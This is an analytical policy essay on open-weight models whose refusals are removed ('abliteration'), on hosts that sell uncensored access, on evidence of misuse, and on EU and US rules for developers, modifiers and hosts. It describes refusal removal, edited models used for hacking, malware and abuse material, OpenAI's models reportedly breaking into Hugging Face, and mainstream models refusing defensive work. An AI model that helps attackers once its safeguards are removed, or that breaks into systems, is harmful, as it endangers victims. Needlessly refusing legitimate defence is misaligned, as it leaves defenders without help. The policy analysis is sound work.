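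The kind of help also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that a lack of capability has done more than a lack of motive to prevent mass-casualty attacks. If so, expert advice from a model could be dangerous even when all the information in it is public, because the model can select what is relevant and correct a beginner's mistakes. But terrorists have often preferred simple and cheap methods, and a person planning a knife attack needs little technical advice.

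For an isolated person, encouragement could matter more than information. Hunter told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, and that this could draw such a person further into the plan. A search engine doesn't offer that encouragement. His concern is plausible, but it rests on demonstrations of what the models write, not on evidence that their encouragement has changed anyone's behaviour.

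The objection is weakest for hacking and fraud, because there a model can both explain the work and do it. The British institute estimated that its simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it by itself in one of ten runs, against a network with no active defenders. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Even if an attacker could have learned every technique from public sources, having a model carry out the attack saves expert labour.

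### What hosting adds to downloadable weights

A hosted model could be larger, better edited or easier to use than the edited models people can already download, so selling access to it could add to the risk of misuse. A host might argue that it adds nothing because those downloads exist. Young used a similar argument to justify releasing edited models for research, noting that people had already published edited versions of most of the same originals. Young had not tested all of those versions and claimed only that comparable models were available, not that they were equally effective.

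Ease of use seems to matter a great deal to whether people adopt models with their safeguards removed. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended such models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before automated editing tools made these models much more plentiful, and it coincided with the spread of software that lets people install and run a model with one command. The timing doesn't prove that convenience caused the growth, but the instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned that software, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

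A hosted service is even more convenient because the customer doesn't need to install a model. 10a Labs found 77 projects that used either the API of Venice.ai, which sells access to ordinary and uncensored models, or a model that Venice.ai had commissioned. The projects included uncensored chatbots, security tools, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

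The benefit of hosting also depends on the task. About 41% of the models that 10a Labs counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A model of that size can write threats or sexual fiction, so people who want such text gain little from a host. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software takes a much larger model, such as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home. Hosting therefore adds most in hacking, where it gives freelance penetration testers and criminals alike access to a large model edited not to refuse.

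The net effect depends on what customers would have used otherwise, and no host has published figures on how many of its customers could have run such a model themselves.

### Harm traced to edited models

People build tools for crime with these models. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Nobody checked this classification, as with 10a Labs' other counts, and the fact that an application exists doesn't show that anyone has used it against a victim.

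Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for criminal use more directly in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They found 52 web applications built on uncensored models and 32 related listings on three underground forums. The listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. They also report that people have used uncensored models for sexual role-play involving children. This is probably the clearest evidence of harmful output in actual use, because the text itself is the abuse material.

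Counts of models and downloads are of limited use for judging the effect of editing. Lin and colleagues count 11,598 uncensored models, but they include any model without adequate safeguards. The most popular, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model that never had refusal training. In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026), who co-founded the AI security company Alice, counts millions of downloads of abliterated models specifically, but one person or automated program can download a model many times.

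Reports of individual misuse are mostly anecdotes. WXXI News describes a person in an Islamic State supporters' chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an editing tool to a person who wanted AI to make scam calls. Neither account shows that the person used an edited model or that anyone was harmed.

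Tech Against Terrorism also tracks public cases in which AI helped someone carry out or prepare terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It lists more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The list is not limited to attacks that used edited models, and it does not show whether the deaths would have happened without AI. At least one known attacker used a mainstream service. According to SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks*, Finnish court records show that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing.

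None of these sources documents a death, a successful terrorist attack or a major cyberattack that investigators have traced to an edited model. That is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Providers of mainstream chatbots often keep records that police can obtain, while a model on a private computer may leave none and a host with zero retention keeps almost none. If investigators identified the AI tool in half of the attacks involving mainstream chatbots but only a tenth of those involving private models, and there were 20 attacks of each kind, the public record would show ten involving chatbots and two involving private models. Investigators would also have to recognise that the model had been edited, which its name may not reveal.

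## Who is responsible: developers, modifiers and hosts

Suppose someone uses an edited copy of GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's computers. Zhipu trained the model, another company removed its refusals, and a host, perhaps the company that removed them, sold access to it. The attacker has committed a crime, but it's much less clear whether any of the companies has broken a rule. Laws that cover AI in general place most duties on developers, few on hosts, and almost none on people who modify a model cheaply.

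### Developers

In the United States, the main federal measure is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

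Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. They said it exempted open-weight models for now but might include them later, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. The government has kept the text secret, so outsiders have to rely on accounts like these.

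The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure, because testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Fortune (2026) points out that it also exempts the models that most worry US officials, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It may make more sense as a way to help smaller American developers catch up by reducing the obstacles they face. In late September the heads of the main American AI companies signed a further document at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Wright reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

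California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. It puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and neither law prohibits developers from publishing weights.

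The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops the model and first supplies it in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties: documenting the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopting a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

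A developer can't avoid this category by pointing to its model's refusal training. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk doesn't exist.

It isn't clear whether GLM-5.3 crosses the EU's line. A common estimate of training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. If Zhipu trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible figure, the estimate would be

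$$6 \times (3.2\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{13}) \approx 5.8\times10^{25}$$

However, many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If GLM-5.3 used a tenth of them, the total would be about $5.8\times10^{24}$, below the EU's threshold. Both figures are below California's threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to recall a model from the market. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office plans to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.

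### Modifiers

A person who modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines reserve this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, they compare the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

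If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

A simple weight edit uses far less compute than either figure. Suppose someone calculates a refusal direction for a model of GLM-5.3's size from 1,000 requests of 100 tokens each. Running the model takes at most about two operations per parameter per token, or $6.4\times10^{16}$ in total. Subtracting the direction from the weights adds only about four operations per weight, or roughly a trillion. The lower of the two fixed thresholds is about 500,000 times the combined total.

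Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 was much more laborious, at about 2,200 GPU-hours. If each processor performed $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the limit for a chip that rents for $2 an hour, the edit took

$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.9\times10^{21}$$

operations. That is about a quarter of the lower fixed threshold and 0.2% of the higher one. Faster chips could bring the total close to the lower threshold, but processors seldom run at full speed, and the Commission doesn't count tests or discarded experiments. To reach the higher threshold with the same chips running at 40% of full speed, a modifier would need about 2.3 million GPU-hours, at a cost of some $4.6 million.

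The Commission chose this test because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but a smaller one might too. Anthropic's edit removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, which is arguably a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission calls the compute test "indicative", and its guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. A regulator could therefore try to treat the editor as a provider. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed the one-third threshold, so an editor would have good grounds to object.

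If the argument succeeded, anyone who edited a model with systemic risk would have to notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risk. A company that hosts its edited model could reduce the risk with filters and account checks, but someone who uploads the weights for anyone to download could do very little to reduce it.

The guidelines also give a reason to hold the original developer responsible. The Commission explains that a large modification shifts duties to the modifier because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how it will change the risk. A developer can easily foresee abliteration, since people have published edited versions of most popular open-weight models. By the same reasoning, the developer of a model with systemic risk should assume in its risk assessment that somebody will remove the refusals.

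American frontier-model law does not regulate people who modify existing models. California counts only the compute that a company has itself used or plans to use, so a person who starts from someone else's weights falls far below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The executive order does affect people who use an edited model to commit crimes, because it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted hacking.

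### Hosts

A European host that runs an unmodified open-weight model normally doesn't become the model's provider, because the developer already is. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the provider's duties. When a developer uploads a model to a site like Hugging Face, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the site.

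A host may still be the provider of an AI *system*, such as a chatbot built around the model, which brings separate duties. New chatbots must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The EU has also banned systems that can create CSAM, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if their makers have not taken reasonable safety measures. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't affect a host that sells only text. But it shows that a legislature can make a lack of safeguards unlawful even if no customer has caused harm. A similar rule could cover help with pathogens.

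Neither the American executive order nor the two state laws impose duties on a company merely for hosting another developer's model. The main constraints on Abliteration.ai are therefore laws on particular content and its contracts with suppliers.

### Testing and staging a release

The director of Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try to remove its refusals before release and publish the result. If removal proves easy and the model has dangerous abilities, the developer would limit or cancel the release. A single attempt costs little, as Anthropic's edit showed, but a thorough test with many methods would cost much more.

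Nearly every model would fail a test of whether its refusals can be removed. Researchers have found a way around each of the technical defences they have tested widely, so a strict pass mark would amount to a ban on capable open weights, and a lenient one would give false reassurance. Requiring developers to publish the result without setting a pass mark would avoid this problem and help hosts and governments know what to expect. But if refusals can nearly always be removed, it would be more useful to test what the edited model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

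Developers can also stage a release, giving defenders access before everyone else. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company used its two-week delay to test and strengthen its controls. Zhipu said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

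A two-week delay is a small burden on a developer and its customers, but it is probably too short. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release, so a two-week delay would have ended before the assessment did. The 30 days in the American framework would have been enough. Fixing flaws also takes time, because the software's users have to install each repair.

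Even a long delay protects only against flaws that someone fixes before release. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Within three days, Abliteration.ai was selling access to an edited version.

### Duties for hosts and repositories

Tech Against Terrorism's director also argues that responsibility should extend along a model's supply chain. Companies that host models would check customers who run edited models at scale, and cloud providers and repositories would also have duties. A law based on this idea could require hosts to run a classifier that detects a few extremely dangerous uses, and to verify the identity of customers who need the classifier relaxed. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar for their closed models.

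The burden of filters and identity checks would fall largely on honest customers. Filters block many harmless requests by mistake, and identity checks take away the anonymity that some researchers and journalists need. Small hosts would also have to pay for filters and staff to handle appeals.

Few people have the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3, which weakens any objection from hosts that a determined criminal would avoid their checks by downloading an edited model. A law could therefore apply only to hosts of models above a certain level of ability. It could also cover unedited models, so lawmakers would not have to define abliteration. The unedited GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, so whether someone has edited a model is a poor guide to whether it will help an attacker.

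A cloud provider that only rents out machines usually can't read the output of a customer's model, but it could find out who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would have helped investigators trace a foreign host even if nobody had filtered its traffic.

Senate negotiators have a broader approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, which generally means a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. If the duty covered hosts, a court might ask whether it was reasonable to remove a model's refusals and put nothing in their place. Unlike a compute threshold, such a duty can adapt to new techniques. But a host wouldn't know what counted as reasonable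 until somebody sued. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak federal duty could replace stronger state ones.

Repositories could remove edited models, label them, or check who downloads them. The European Commission accepts that a developer can verify users' identities and still qualify for the open-source exemptions in European law, provided the process doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example by nationality. Verification would make it harder for casual users to get a dangerous model, but would also inconvenience students and volunteers. Removal would take edited models away from the researchers who need them to test defences. Both measures fail once somebody puts a copy on another site.

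### The case for open weights

On 20 July 2026 American journalists reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. That changed as more companies joined, and the version that Microsoft published has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, but the hosts Together AI and Fireworks AI did, as did Venice, which sells access to uncensored models.

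The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying the leading developers' prices for every task. Customers can also keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs, and avoid depending on one supplier. A November 2026 report by two congressional committees supports much of this. It found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, supplied 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through the router OpenRouter. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

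The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. The best example is Hugging Face, which wanted AI to help it investigate after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Safeguards made the leading American models refuse, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that helped without anyone having to edit it.

Huang and the other signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for harms that start small, such as fraud, because a government can observe the first cases and respond. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the catastrophe.

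Supporters of open weights often accuse closed developers of wanting restrictions for commercial reasons. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* on the conservative site Townhall, claims that the largest companies are pushing for federal rules that would limit open models and weaken competition. A restriction would certainly help companies that sell closed models, since some of their rivals' customers would have to switch to them. But closed developers disagree among themselves. OpenAI signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

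The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI earn money by hosting models that other companies paid to train. Both sides stand to profit from the policy they recommend, so their motives are a poor reason to prefer either side's policy.

### Limits on the most capable weights

Several American proposals would let the government stop the release or use of a dangerous model. The Senate draft includes this power, as does a House bill that Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays a Reuters report, independent evaluators would examine leading models and report any immediate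 danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a judge to block the model, but would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people.

The word "imminent" makes this a weak safeguard for open weights. Before release, the government may struggle to show that disaster is imminent, because the danger depends on what other people later do with the model. After release, the evidence may be better, but a court can no longer stop people from running their own copies. It could only order American companies to stop hosting the model.

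None of these proposals is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents. Her version would override only less strict state laws.

Limiting the release of the most capable weights would sacrifice some of the benefits Huang describes. The usual objection is that it would also be futile, because another developer would soon publish an equally capable model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at only four to seven months for hacking. A short lag means a limit achieves less than its supporters might hope, but it could still do more good than harm. If one developer withholds a model and another publishes its equal six months later, honest users and attackers both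 lose six months of use. The limit is worthwhile if the harm in those months would have exceeded the benefits, or if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

A more serious objection is that American limits would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers, whose models American companies already use heavily. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade to prevent this. The leading American developers want an antitrust exemption to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models regularly, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank admits that it may be hard to find models good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish. It also matters whether the evaluators would test each model with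 its refusals removed, since someone would soon remove them from the published weights.

Other American measures focus on where a model comes from. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The administration has also discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These measures may reduce dependence on China, but they do not address abliteration, which also works on American models.

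### After publication and across borders

Neither developers nor governments can retrieve weights that people have downloaded. If the European Commission ordered a recall, companies in the EU would have to stop supplying the model, but copies on private computers would still work. A developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

Governments can still reduce the damage from a published model by acting against hosts and helping potential victims protect themselves. Such protection may gradually make an old model less dangerous for hacking, as software makers repair the flaws it can find. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines, take much longer to build, so a mistaken release is probably harder to make up for in biology than in cybersecurity.

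A host in a country without strict rules can take published weights, edit them and sell access all over the world. This weakens every proposal, though not equally:

| Proposal | What a host abroad can do | What the proposal can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Removal tests before release | Edit any model that its developer publishes despite a poor result | Persuade some developers not to publish |
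| Staged release | Start selling an edited version when the delay ends | Repairs made during the delay protect everyone |
| Classifiers and identity checks | Sell the same model without them | Make misuse harder for customers who stay with domestic hosts |
| Duties on cloud providers | Rent machines from a foreign provider | Cut the host off from the largest suppliers |
| Rules for repositories | Keep a private copy or publish it elsewhere | Make casual downloading harder |
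| Limits on publishing weights | Use a comparable model from another country | Keep the restricted model away from hosts everywhere, unless someone leaks or steals it |

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that supplies a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there. In practice, the Commission has little power to enforce the Act against a company with no staff, money or suppliers in Europe. Limits on publication would work best if the United States and China both adopted them, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

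US rules are currently permissive enough that a host doesn't need to go abroad. Abliteration.ai operates from California, so Congress could regulate it quite easily. If it did, a competitor could set up abroad, but it would need enough processors to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 and a way to accept payments from its customers.
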